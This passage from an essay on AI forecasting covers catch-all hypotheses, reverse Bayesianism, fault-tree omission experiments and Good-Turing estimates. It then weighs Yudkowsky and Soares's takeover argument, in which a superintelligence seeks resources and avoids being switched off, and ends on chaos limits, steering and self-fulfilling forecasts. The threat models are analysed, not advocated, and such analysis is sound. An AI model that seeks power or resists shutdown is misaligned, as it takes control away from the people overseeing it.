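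The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe someone who doesn't know which film is showing at the local cinema. They expect a thriller or a comedy, in French or German, which makes four combinations. If they realise that the dialogue could be easy or difficult, each combination splits in two. If they realise instead that the film could be a drama, they have to add two combinations, a French drama and a German one.

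Forecasters of AI both split listed possibilities and add new ones. Dividing "AI speeds up science" into faster mathematics and faster laboratory work splits a possibility, while janus added a new one, simulators, to Bostrom's list of types of advanced AI.

A forecaster can split a possibility into parts without changing the rest of the forecast, for example by dividing 30% into 20% and 10%. In practice, though, people tend to give the parts a higher total than they gave the whole. Giving weight to a new possibility means lowering the probability of at least one other, because the old list already added up to 100%.

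### The catch-all and Bayes' rule

A forecaster can prepare for additions to a list of possibilities by including a catch-all, the hypothesis that something not on the list will happen. This makes the list complete by definition, but it causes problems when the forecaster tries to learn from evidence.

The standard method of learning from evidence is Bayes' rule. If H is one of *n* listed hypotheses, C is the catch-all and E is the evidence, then

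P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) + … + P(E | Hₙ) × P(Hₙ) + P(E | C) × P(C)]

To use the rule, the forecaster has to say how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis, including the catch-all hypothesis that "something else" is true. But nobody can do this for the catch-all without knowing what the something else is.

Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to the hypothesis that AI will keep speeding up its own development, 40% to the hypothesis that progress will soon level off, and 10% to the catch-all. AI then settles a long list of famous mathematics problems within a few months. The forecaster thinks this had a 60% chance of happening if AI is speeding up its own development and a 10% chance if progress is about to level off. The new probabilities depend on the missing number:

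| Chance of the evidence under "something else" | Speeding up | Levelling off | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| 30% | 81% | 11% | 8% |
| 100% | 68% | 9% | 23% |

In every row, speeding up is 7.5 times as likely as levelling off, because the missing number changes both probabilities by the same factor. The philosopher Wesley Salmon therefore recommended in 1990 that scientists use Bayes' rule only to compare the theories they have. This is sound advice for choosing between two theories of AI progress, but a government deciding whether to prepare for rapid progress needs to know how probable it is, and the ratio alone doesn't provide that.

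The missing number matters most when the evidence was unlikely under every listed hypothesis. If the catch-all starts at 10% and the evidence had only a 2% chance under both listed hypotheses, the catch-all stays at 10% if the evidence also had a 2% chance under it, but rises to about 62% if that chance was 30%. The AI Futures Project was in a similar position in November 2026, when METR estimated a speed-up that had less than a 4% chance under the project's own model. The model may simply have had the wrong settings, but such a result is also a reason to take unlisted explanations more seriously. Anyone who had given the catch-all 0% could not raise it in response, since Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero.

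Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all always makes sense. Understanding "none of the above" seems to require some grasp of the full set of possibilities, and by assumption people can't describe part of that set. They accept that people can hold beliefs about very abstract possibilities, but not that every rational person must include a catch-all. This worry is smaller for forecasters if the question has clear rules for settling it. A panel could ask what the main cause of job losses will be in 2035, list six causes, and add "none of these". Judges could settle that question in 2035, even though nobody now knows what the seventh cause might be.

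### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for what to do when somebody does think of a new possibility. If A and B are two incompatible possibilities from the old list, P is the old probability and P⁺ the new one, then

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to gradual progress, 30% to a fast takeoff and 20% to a stall. A colleague then suggests that companies might stop selling their best AI and use it only to run their own businesses. If the forecaster gives this possibility 10% and scales the other three down proportionally, they become 45%, 27% and 18%.

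The name comes from the method's resemblance to Bayes' rule run backwards. When evidence rules out a possibility, Bayes' rule removes it and scales up the others in proportion. Here the forecaster adds a possibility and scales the others down in proportion. If the forecaster later learned that companies will keep selling their best AI, Bayes' rule would restore the original 50%, 30% and 20%.

Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how much probability a new possibility should get. The 10% in the example is a judgment, and 1% or 40% would satisfy the rule equally well. The rule also doesn't prepare the forecaster for further discoveries. Karni and Vierø (2016) later extended their approach to people who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine, and who hold beliefs about how likely such a discovery is.

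When a forecaster learns of a possibility missing from the list, the catch-all for unlisted possibilities should sometimes grow. If a colleague finds an important omission within five minutes, for example, the list was probably worse than the forecaster thought. The forecaster could instead take the new possibility's probability entirely from the catch-all and leave the listed possibilities alone, but then every discovery would make further discoveries look less likely.

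### When a new possibility changes the old odds

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism fails whenever the new possibility is relevant to the comparison between the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This adds a possibility to your list and also makes friendship much more likely compared with an affair, because you now have an innocent explanation for what you saw.

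They find the same pattern in the history of physics. Nineteenth-century physicists had opinions about whether the measured speed of light would depend on how fast the observer was moving. When they learned of Einstein's special theory of relativity, they had to make room for another theory and also change the relative odds they gave to the two answers about light.

Splitting a possibility can also have this effect. Suppose the person going to the cinema knows that its owner has simple tastes. Once they realise that films differ in how difficult the dialogue is, they expect easy dialogue. They associate easy dialogue with thrillers, so they now consider a thriller more likely relative to a comedy than they did before.

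Something similar could easily happen with AI. A new model scores far higher than the last one on a test, and a forecaster puts the odds at nine to one that it is much more capable rather than about the same. The forecaster then learns that the software around a model can greatly affect its score, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Keeping the odds at nine to one would be a mistake.

Defenders of the rule could reply that people in these examples first notice a possibility, keeping the old ratios, and then learn something from it in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the two steps that could count as new evidence, so the second step seems to be added just to save the rule. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also divides the process into two stages, but he does so because he argues that philosophers must explain how people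 revise the set of possibilities before saying how probabilities should extend to the new set. Schipper (2025) shows that people who are even slightly unsure of their original probabilities may appear to break the rule, because a new idea can lead them to adopt a different set of probabilities.

A forecaster who thinks of a new possibility can sensibly start by keeping the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones, provided the new possibility has no bearing on the reasons for those ratios. If it offers another explanation for evidence the forecaster has already used, the forecaster should weigh that evidence again.

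### What people leave for "other"

These rules assume people notice that their list is incomplete, but they often don't. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They showed students a fault tree (a diagram of the ways something can go wrong) for a car that won't start, and asked them to estimate how many of every 100 failures came from each cause. Some students saw a diagram with three of its main branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the diagram probably didn't cover all possibilities, and every diagram included a category for all other problems.

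| Cause | Full diagram (93 people) | Pruned diagram (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

The missing causes belonged under "all other problems", so students who remembered them should have given that category 46.8%, but the students gave it 14.0%. If we delete the three branches from the full diagram and scale up the rest in proportion, "all other problems" gets 12.8%, the battery 43.3% and the fuel system 31.6%. The students gave almost exactly these figures, as if starters and ignition systems never failed.

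Another 26 students saw a diagram without the battery, fuel and engine branches. They gave "other" 22.7%, though it should have had 61.1%. In a second study, people who saw a pruned diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, assigned 21.5% to "other" when they should have assigned 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which is a little harsh. If the mechanics had overlooked the omissions completely, they would have assigned about 10%, so they closed roughly a third of the gap, whereas the students with the same diagram closed almost none of it. However, the experiment included only 29 mechanics, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

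Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations for why people underestimate causes left off a diagram. People may not think of the missing causes, they may count them under a heading that is still there, or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. The last explanation is especially worrying for AI forecasts, because readers of a professional-looking report with four scenarios have good reason to assume that its writers considered the alternatives. Forecasters could guard against this by writing their own list before they look at anyone else's.

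The possibilities a list omits can be ordinary. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables were too close together. Engineers knew about fires and cables but had treated the five systems as independent. A catch-all for AI should allow for unexpected combinations of familiar events as well as new concepts.

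### Estimating from past surprises

Grant and Quiggin, two economists whom Steele and Stefánsson discuss, suggest setting the catch-all's probability from past experience of having missed things. A statistical method for a closely related problem already exists. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. Biologists use it to estimate how likely it is that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they haven't yet seen. If *N* is the number of observations so far and *N*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, then

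P(the next observation is of a new kind) ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

Suppose a forecaster collects 40 cases in which AI surprised experts. Fourteen were abilities that arrived early, nine were delays in building things, seven were political reversals, and five were unexpected uses by the public. Each of the remaining five was the only one of its kind. The chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is about 5/40, or 12.5%.

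If one of the 40 surprises is set aside at random, its kind will be missing from the other 39 only if it is one of the five single cases. The chance of that is 5/40. If the next surprise comes from the same source as the earlier ones, its chance of being a new kind should be about the same. The forecaster should therefore expect 1.25 new kinds over the next ten surprises, and should leave more room for them in a forecast for the distant future than in one for next year.

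The 12.5% estimate is rough even if the method applies. Another 40 surprises from the same source might easily have included three single cases or eight, which would give 7.5% or 20%. The estimate also depends on how the forecaster groups the surprises. If every surprise counts as unique, the estimate is 100%, and if they all count as "AI did something unexpected", it is zero. Forecasters have no rules for grouping surprises like the fairly settled ones biologists have for what counts as a species.

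The method is hard to apply to AI mainly because it assumes that every observation comes from the same mixture of kinds, so that the order in which they arrive doesn't matter. AI surprises are unlikely to meet this condition. Developers change their methods, and surprises from the years when they mostly made models bigger may be a poor sample of those that will come from large groups of agents doing research. If AI starts to produce many of the new ideas itself, the mixture could change even faster.

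Surprises also come in clusters. If ten of the 40 resulted from one new training method, the forecaster has only 31 independent observations, and the estimate becomes 5/31, or 16%. The collection includes only surprises that people noticed and remembered, so it probably overrepresents dramatic ones. The method is still useful as a check. If one past surprise in eight was the only one of its kind, a forecaster who leaves 1% for new kinds of surprise should be able to explain why they will be so much rarer in future.

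### Theories that nobody had considered

The philosopher Kyle Stanford drew a similar lesson from the history of science in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists usually choose a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they consider. Stanford argued that scientists repeatedly accepted the best theory they had considered, and their successors later replaced it with one that the earlier evidence also supported but nobody had thought of at the time. He inferred that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives to their theories too.

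One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin thought that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and shape the same part of the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grow from the same inherited material. A more careful comparison of the theories he did consider would therefore not have led him to this idea.

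Critics reply that science now has far more researchers and better instruments, so it may miss fewer alternatives. Stanford answers that professional science has also become more conservative, since researchers depend on grants from committees of their peers. Even if he is right, a missing theory doesn't always spoil a forecast. Astronomers predicted eclipses very well with Newton's physics before relativity was known. Similarly, a forecaster can extend a trend in AI's abilities without having the right explanation for it, and will go wrong only where the right explanation implies something different, though usually nobody knows in advance where that is.

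### DiGiovanni's argument

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that unawareness is a more serious problem than most people who plan for the distant future admit. He divides it into two parts: the possibilities we know about are too coarse to evaluate precisely, and others aren't on our list at all.

"AI takes control from humanity" is a coarse possibility that includes futures where the AI kills everyone and futures where it leaves people comfortable but powerless. Two forecasters may both give it 20% while expecting very different things. Splitting it into narrower possibilities helps only up to a point. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future, such as whether one system or many take control, produce 1,024 combinations, and each still covers a huge variety of worlds.

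The unlisted possibilities are a worse problem, in his view, because the list is not a fair sample. People tend to think of possibilities that interest them, that their friends discuss or that they happened to read about. We can't assume that the missing possibilities resemble the listed ones or that their good and bad effects cancel out. This also weakens the estimate based on past surprises, which works only if the sample is fair.

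DiGiovanni adds a historical argument much like Stanford's. People who tried to improve the distant future have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions. For instance, early warnings about the dangers of AI may have helped inspire the founding of the companies now racing to build it. He concludes that concern for everyone's welfare, however distant, gives us no reason to prefer any course of action, including doing nothing, over any other.

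That conclusion depends on estimates of how good or bad the whole future will be. Unawareness is less of a problem for forecasts of particular events. Suppose a forecaster gives the catch-all a 20% probability, and the listed possibilities together imply a 50% chance that unemployment will exceed 15% in 2040. Under the catch-all, the chance could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall probability is between 40% and 60%, which is imprecise but still useful. An estimate of total welfare has no such limits, because an unlisted future could be enormously better or worse than anything on the list. The 40% to 60% range still depends on the 20% figure, though, and DiGiovanni's point about unfair samples is a good reason not to trust that figure very far.

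### The objection from successful forecasters

Superforecasters seem to be evidence against DiGiovanni's view. They give fairly accurate probabilities for complicated events, such as a war ending by a certain date, without listing every way the event could happen. They apparently make some allowance, by intuition, for things they haven't thought of.

He replies that wars depend on social forces that people know reasonably well. An unforeseen event in a war is usually a variation on something familiar, whereas the long-term effects of superintelligence may depend on completely different mechanisms. He accepts that intuition works in everyday life, because we understand how ordinary things work and have a long record of success with them. You can be confident that a sandwich won't kill you without considering every way it might. We have neither that understanding nor that record for the effects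 of superintelligence. He also notes that superforecasters' probabilities for disasters caused by AI differ by several orders of magnitude even after long debate, which would be strange if their intuition had reliably accounted for everything important.

This is a good reply about the distant future but a weaker one about the next few years. Superforecasters can disagree widely about a question even if some of them are well calibrated on it. Their poor results on AI in the 2022 tournament don't support DiGiovanni much either. Everyone in the tournament knew what a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad was, and the superforecasters gave AI too little chance of winning one. They might have made that error even with a complete list of possibilities.

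### The practical case for ignoring unawareness

One critic of DiGiovanni argues that we may ignore unawareness for practical reasons, even if we can't refute him. The critic imagines a gambler who has no memories and faces a box of 100 balls, each red or blue. The gambler looks at 99 of them, and all are red. If the gambler began by favouring simple patterns, they now think the last ball is more than 99% likely to be red. If they began by treating all 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements of colours as equally likely, they still put the chance at 50%, because the two remaining arrangements are equally likely.

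The gambler cannot learn from any observation which starting point was right. But treating all arrangements as equally likely prevents the gambler from ever learning anything about the next ball, while favouring patterns allows a lot of learning if patterns exist. The critic thinks it is reasonable to choose the starting point that makes learning possible. Similarly, we could start by assuming that our actions rarely have enormous effects, and give little weight to arguments whose conclusions change with every small change in an uncertain number. Statisticians do something similar when they prefer a smooth curve to one that bends to pass through every point.

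This is a reasonable defence of a way of making decisions, but it doesn't make a forecast more accurate. The gambler's need to learn doesn't change the colour of the last ball. The assumption that most effects are small is also least plausible for transformative AI, whose effects are enormous by definition.

Forecasters can safely ignore unlisted possibilities when they have checked that including them would make little difference. In a forecast of next year's score on an existing benchmark, reserving 1% or 2% for unlisted possibilities would change the forecast by at most that much. But a list of AI's main effects on society in 2060 is almost certainly missing something important, so a forecaster who makes the listed possibilities add up to 100% is giving at least some of them too much probability.

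## Predicting a mind more capable than the forecaster

A list of possible futures is especially likely to have gaps if something cleverer than the forecaster will choose what happens. A superintelligence could think of options that no person would consider, perhaps using concepts people cannot grasp. Some writers have concluded that we cannot forecast what happens after such a mind arrives. Others think we could predict the results of its actions better than the actions themselves.

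### Vinge's wall

The best-known version of the pessimistic view comes from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected technology to produce minds more intelligent than ours, probably between 2005 and 2030. These minds would speed up progress, partly by creating even more intelligent ones. He called this event the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first, because their careful extrapolations kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

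The strong form of the claim is that nobody can foresee anything about the world after the Singularity, while the weak form is only that nobody can foresee a superior mind's particular actions. The strong form is false as stated. If current physics is right, for example, no superintelligence will send a message faster than light. Vinge did not keep to the strong form himself. Although he said he had only analogies for the first months after the Singularity, he predicted that superhuman minds would escape physical confinement, communicate much faster than speech allows, and copy and merge parts of themselves.

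How much the weak form rules out depends on the kind of mind being predicted. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", which no speeding up of a human mind could match. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. We can say something about a mind that is merely fast by asking what skilled people would do with a few centuries, but that method doesn't work for a strongly superhuman mind.

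### Knowing who will win

Yudkowsky accepts the weak form and rejects the strong one. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they explain that they could not predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish unless they were at least as good at chess as it is, since anyone who always knew its next move could play it. But they could easily predict that Stockfish would beat them.

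Yudkowsky has also used the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. The friend chooses each turn because it leads to the airport, so a closed road would change the route but not the destination. Even with a thermostat set to 20°C, we can predict roughly how warm the room will be next Tuesday, but not when the heating will come on.

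Chess players can put numbers on such predictions with Elo ratings, which bear the name of the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a gap of 400 points, this is 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91, so the stronger player should collect about 91 points from 100 games.

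| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

The formula contains nothing about moves. It works because we know that both players want to win, because the rules stay fixed, and because the players have already shown their strength in many games.

### How far the chess example carries over

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves deny that anyone would know what a superintelligence wanted. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases them as arguing that knowing how natural selection or training shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want in new circumstances. For example, nobody could easily have predicted from evolution that people would like ice cream or sex with contraception. So the chess example shows at most that a superintelligence would get what it wanted, not what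 that would be.

To fill this gap, they rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and with nobody able to switch the machine off. This is a good reason to expect a powerful AI with ambitious goals to seek resources, but a weaker reason to expect it to take everything. An AI with limited aims, or one that cared somewhat about people, might stop much sooner.

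The rules are also less helpful outside a game. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that knowing the rules of chess does not mean knowing all their consequences, and that a stronger player's surprising move reveals a consequence we had missed. In the physical world, nobody knows all the rules. Understanding AI's review of the book, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, argues that even very clever people have to run experiments, which are slow and often produce surprises. Chess players also see the whole board, while generals know little about the enemy's position.

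Vaccine development gives each side some support. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an essay about the limits of intelligence, notes that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days but may need a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. Greater intelligence could save little time on the design. It might save time on testing, but only if an AI could predict the results of some experiments well enough to skip them.

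Nobody has measured the strength of a superintelligence. It is stronger than us by definition, so saying that it would outplay us doesn't show that any particular system is a superintelligence. Elo ratings put strength on a single scale. If Ana is rated 400 points above Ben, and Ben 400 above Cleo, the formula gives Ana an expected score of 0.99 against Cleo. This kind of inference may fail for an AI that is much better than us at some tasks and worse at others, because no single rating gap describes it.

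Chess players also start with equal pieces, whereas a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. If a head start in pieces were worth 600 rating points to the weaker player, an opponent who was 400 points stronger would have an expected score of only 0.24. Another commenter on the pinball essay wrote that even an infinitely intelligent Go player would lose to an average one who received enough extra stones. Someone replied that people are giving AI systems as many stones as they can. That reply has some force, because companies voluntarily connect AI to their computers and money, so the human head start may shrink before any conflict begins.

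Understanding AI adds that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped to win the Second World War without gaining political power, while less brilliant politicians stayed in charge. The example shows that intelligence does not automatically bring control. But it is weak evidence about an AI that seeks control, because Fermi and Turing were not trying to take power, and the gap in intelligence between them and Roosevelt was small compared with the gap Yudkowsky and Soares imagine between AI and humans.

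### Endpoints and paths

The book includes a story in which an AI destroys humanity. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the story "isn't a prediction". They accept that, by the conjunction rule, any one path soon becomes improbable as details are added. But they argue that the outcome can be easier to predict than the path, because many paths may lead to the same outcome.

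Their example is an ice cube in hot water. Nobody can predict where each molecule will go, but everyone knows the ice will melt. We can even calculate the final temperature. Melting 30 grams of ice takes about 10,000 joules, so if the glass holds 200 grams of water at 80°C, the mixture will settle at about 59°C, ignoring heat lost to the glass and the air. The calculation needs only the total energy, which is the same whatever path the molecules take.

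Most forecasts get worse as they reach further ahead, so anyone who says that the end is easier to predict than the next step needs a special reason. Climate scientists, for example, can say more about the average temperature in 2100 under a given level of emissions than about the weather two months from now, because day-to-day variations largely cancel out and the effect of greenhouse gases does not. A similar claim about AI needs a comparably dominant cause. Yudkowsky and Soares think that cause is a superior mind steering towards goals that nobody chose.

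To see what the argument requires, let E be the endpoint. Its probability is

P(E) = P(path 1) × P(E | path 1) + P(path 2) × P(E | path 2) + …

where the list covers every path. P(E) can be high even though each path is very unlikely, but only if E is likely on nearly all of them. Suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of path, and E has a 95% chance on each. Then P(E) is 95%. If the chance is only 20% on three of the ten, P(E) falls to about 73%. A long list of routes to disaster therefore proves little unless someone has also looked for the routes that lead elsewhere.

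The story in the book offers alternatives at several points, and all of them end badly, so the ending doesn't depend on one lucky break for the AI. But Yudkowsky and Soares chose the alternatives themselves, so these are not a fair sample of what could happen. Yudkowsky once set himself a stricter standard in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. He tried to ask whether a future was allowed or prohibited, instead of what would happen, and he expected forced conclusions to be rare. By that standard, he and Soares have to show that nearly every future in which humanity survives is prohibited, not just that extinction could follow in many ways.

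An endpoint can also be predictable under one description and not under another. "Stockfish wins" corresponds to "the AI achieves its aims", which follows almost from the definition of superintelligence. "Everyone dies" is a further claim about what those aims are. I. J. Good, who published the method for estimating unseen species, predicted an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, and Vinge quotes him. Good thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. So the same explosion could end very well or very badly, depending on that condition. (He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000.)

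The phrase "the AI" may mislead, because there may be many systems with different aims. We could know that each is smarter than we are and still not know which will prevail or what they will agree on. Vinge doubted that our idea of separate, unchanging minds would still apply once minds could copy and merge parts of themselves. A forecast that depends on one machine defeating humanity would then describe the wrong kind of contest.

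Finally, the endpoint is predictable only if nobody intervenes, just as the ice will melt unless somebody takes it out of the glass. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to intervene by never building superintelligence, so their forecast is conditional, as the "if" in their title makes clear. Vinge was more fatalistic. He thought the Singularity would happen if it was possible, because a country that banned the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first.

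People might still respond to a superintelligence by using other AI systems. A review in Understanding AI points out that a chess player facing Stockfish can run a second copy and play whatever it recommends, for about an even chance of winning. The reviewer expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly cleverer than the best people, and expects rivals to match it within months. Humanity would then have the second-best AI as an adviser. In Elo terms, an opponent 800 points ahead of people alone might be only 100 points ahead of people with that adviser, which would lower its expected score from 0.99 to 0.64.

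This works only if the adviser is on our side. A copy of Stockfish has no preference about who wins, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows how to make a very capable AI care about what its users want. The reviewer agrees that people won't be able to design AI models that predictably follow instructions, but expects people to keep making copies that will help defend us. These two views are compatible if partial control is good enough, for instance if each system is reliable most of the time and several can check one another. The main disagreement is probably about whether partial control would be enough, and the chess example can't settle that.

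An argument about the endpoint is also hard to test. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this criticism of the book. If every path leads to extinction, no event along the way counts against the theory, and nobody would be alive to confirm the prediction if it came true. The argument's premises are easier to test than its conclusion. Researchers can check whether training gives AI systems the goals their designers intended, and whether instilling those goals gets easier or harder as the systems improve. If it kept getting easier, the case for extinction would be much weaker, even before any superintelligence existed.

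### Chaos and the limits of foresight

A superintelligence would have to make forecasts too. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argue that even unlimited thinking power would run into ceilings, because parts of the world are chaotic. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Let δ₀ be the error in the first measurement and Δ the largest error the forecaster can accept. Let λ be the rate at which errors grow, which physicists call the Lyapunov exponent. As *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) explains, predictions remain useful only up to about

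*T* ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

Making the measurement ten times more precise adds ln 10 ÷ λ, or about 2.3/λ, to this time. The gain is the same however precise the measurement already was, so each further increase of 2.3/λ requires another tenfold improvement in precision.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how quickly a small error in a ball's position grows as the ball bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gaps *L* between them are 5 cm. If two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart, they hit the curved surface at slightly different angles and bounce off in directions that differ by at least 2*d*/*R*. After crossing the gap, they are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart. Here 2*L*/*R* is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

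| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | about 2 |
| 1 micrometre | about 6 |
| 1 nanometre | about 10 |
| Width of an atom | about 12 |

Each tenfold gain in precision lets a forecaster predict only about 1.4 more bounces of the ball. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from measuring the ball's position much more precisely than the width of an atom without making its speed less certain, so no mind could predict the path for much more than 12 bounces.

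Knowing the laws of a chaotic system perfectly does not remove the limit on how far ahead it can be predicted. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple chaotic rule called the logistic map, which turns each number *x* between 0 and 1 into 4*x*(1 − *x*). Errors roughly double at each step, so every extra decimal digit in the starting number adds about 3.3 steps of reliable prediction. An exact formula gives the value at any later step directly, but it has almost the same limit because it magnifies the starting error just as quickly. Angelidis and colleagues remove the limit by starting from an exact fraction and keeping every later fraction exact. Nobody can do that for the atmosphere, because no instrument gives its exact state.

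The limit of prediction is much harder to find for a real system than for a rule on paper. Meteorologists long believed that nobody could usefully forecast a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged this with GraphCast, an AI weather model. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the initial data to make GraphCast's forecast match what had happened. Average error at ten days fell by 86%, and in a smaller set of longer runs the forecasts kept some skill for at least 33 days.

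The adjustments depended on knowing the later weather, so these were not real forecasts. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted data to a different model, its errors fell by at most 21%, so many of the adjustments probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults. The experiment shows that suitable starting data exist, but not that anyone could find them in time. Even so, it is a reason not to treat today's best forecasts as the limit for any mind. According to a reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, forecasting in general also has a barrier, but probably nobody knows whether it is close to today's best forecasters or far beyond them.

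Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. Even if it is, manipulation may not require precise forecasts. Heninger and Johnson themselves note that the overall statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its exact path is not. An advertiser, for example, can't predict what any one customer will do, but can tell which of two advertisements sells more.

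### Steering instead of predicting

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also imply that people could not have built cities or travelled to the moon, since they live in a chaotic world too. Chaos would protect us from a cleverer mind only if we had already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting, and there is little reason to think we have.

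The writer gwern made a more specific objection in the comments on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. Good pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and shooting it up a ramp that brings it back, rather than trying to forecast twelve bounces. Heninger had described this strategy himself, and took it as evidence that chaos limits skill. But players care about their score, and chaos limits only how well they can predict the ball among the disks.

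Frequent corrections can also replace long forecasts. Suppose a machine could measure the ball to within 0.1 mm and nudge it back on course after every bounce. The error would grow to about 0.5 mm before each correction and then shrink back to 0.1 mm, for thousands of bounces. gwern gives the example of fusion reactors, where fast control systems hold a turbulent plasma in place although nobody can predict its motion for long. An engineer can predict that the plasma will stay inside the reactor without predicting any of the corrections, just as a passenger can predict arriving at the airport.

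A superintelligence could therefore achieve a distant goal without foreseeing the route, provided it could keep watching and intervening. Commenters on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replied that a chaotic system stops following a plan once the planner loses contact with it, and that other agents may be steering it too. An opponent who reacts faster can cancel the effect of a small intervention with much less intelligence than planning it took. The opponent can also base its decisions on random numbers that the planner cannot guess.

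## Scenarios that prepare for the future or change it

People can read a published forecast of their own behaviour. If they act on it, the forecast becomes one of the causes of what happens. This effect is called reflexivity. Predicting an eclipse doesn't affect when it happens, but a forecast about AI can affect how AI develops, because its readers include people who build, fund and regulate AI.

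### Forecasts that people act on

A forecast is self-fulfilling if people's belief in it helps to bring the event about, and self-defeating if their belief helps to prevent it. Customers who expect a bank to fail will withdraw their money, which can ruin a sound bank. Traffic forecasts can be self-defeating, as *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

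The sociologist Robert Merton, who popularised the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", used it for beliefs that are false at first and become true because people act on them, a definition quoted in *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024). Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, doesn't quite fit this definition, because it began as an accurate observation. Sarma and colleagues describe how it then became a target that the American chip industry built its technology roadmaps around. Gordon Moore said that every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. The trend therefore lasted partly because people expected it to last. If AI companies came to treat METR's time horizon as a target, its doublings would partly measure how hard they were trying to meet it.

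A warning can also help cause something like the danger it describes. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that Germany might be exploring atomic weapons. Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, recount how the letter led the United States to speed up its research, which became the Manhattan Project. Germany never built a bomb, but the United States did, and an arms race with the Soviet Union followed.

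### How a published forecast can still be right

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reflexivity makes accurate economic forecasting impossible. Any forecast with enough authority would change what people do and so make itself wrong. If the forecaster allowed for this and published a corrected forecast, people would react to that one too, and so on forever.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that this does not follow, and Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election forecasts in the same year. Let *f* be the published forecast and *R*(*f*) the outcome that follows once people have read it. The forecast is correct if

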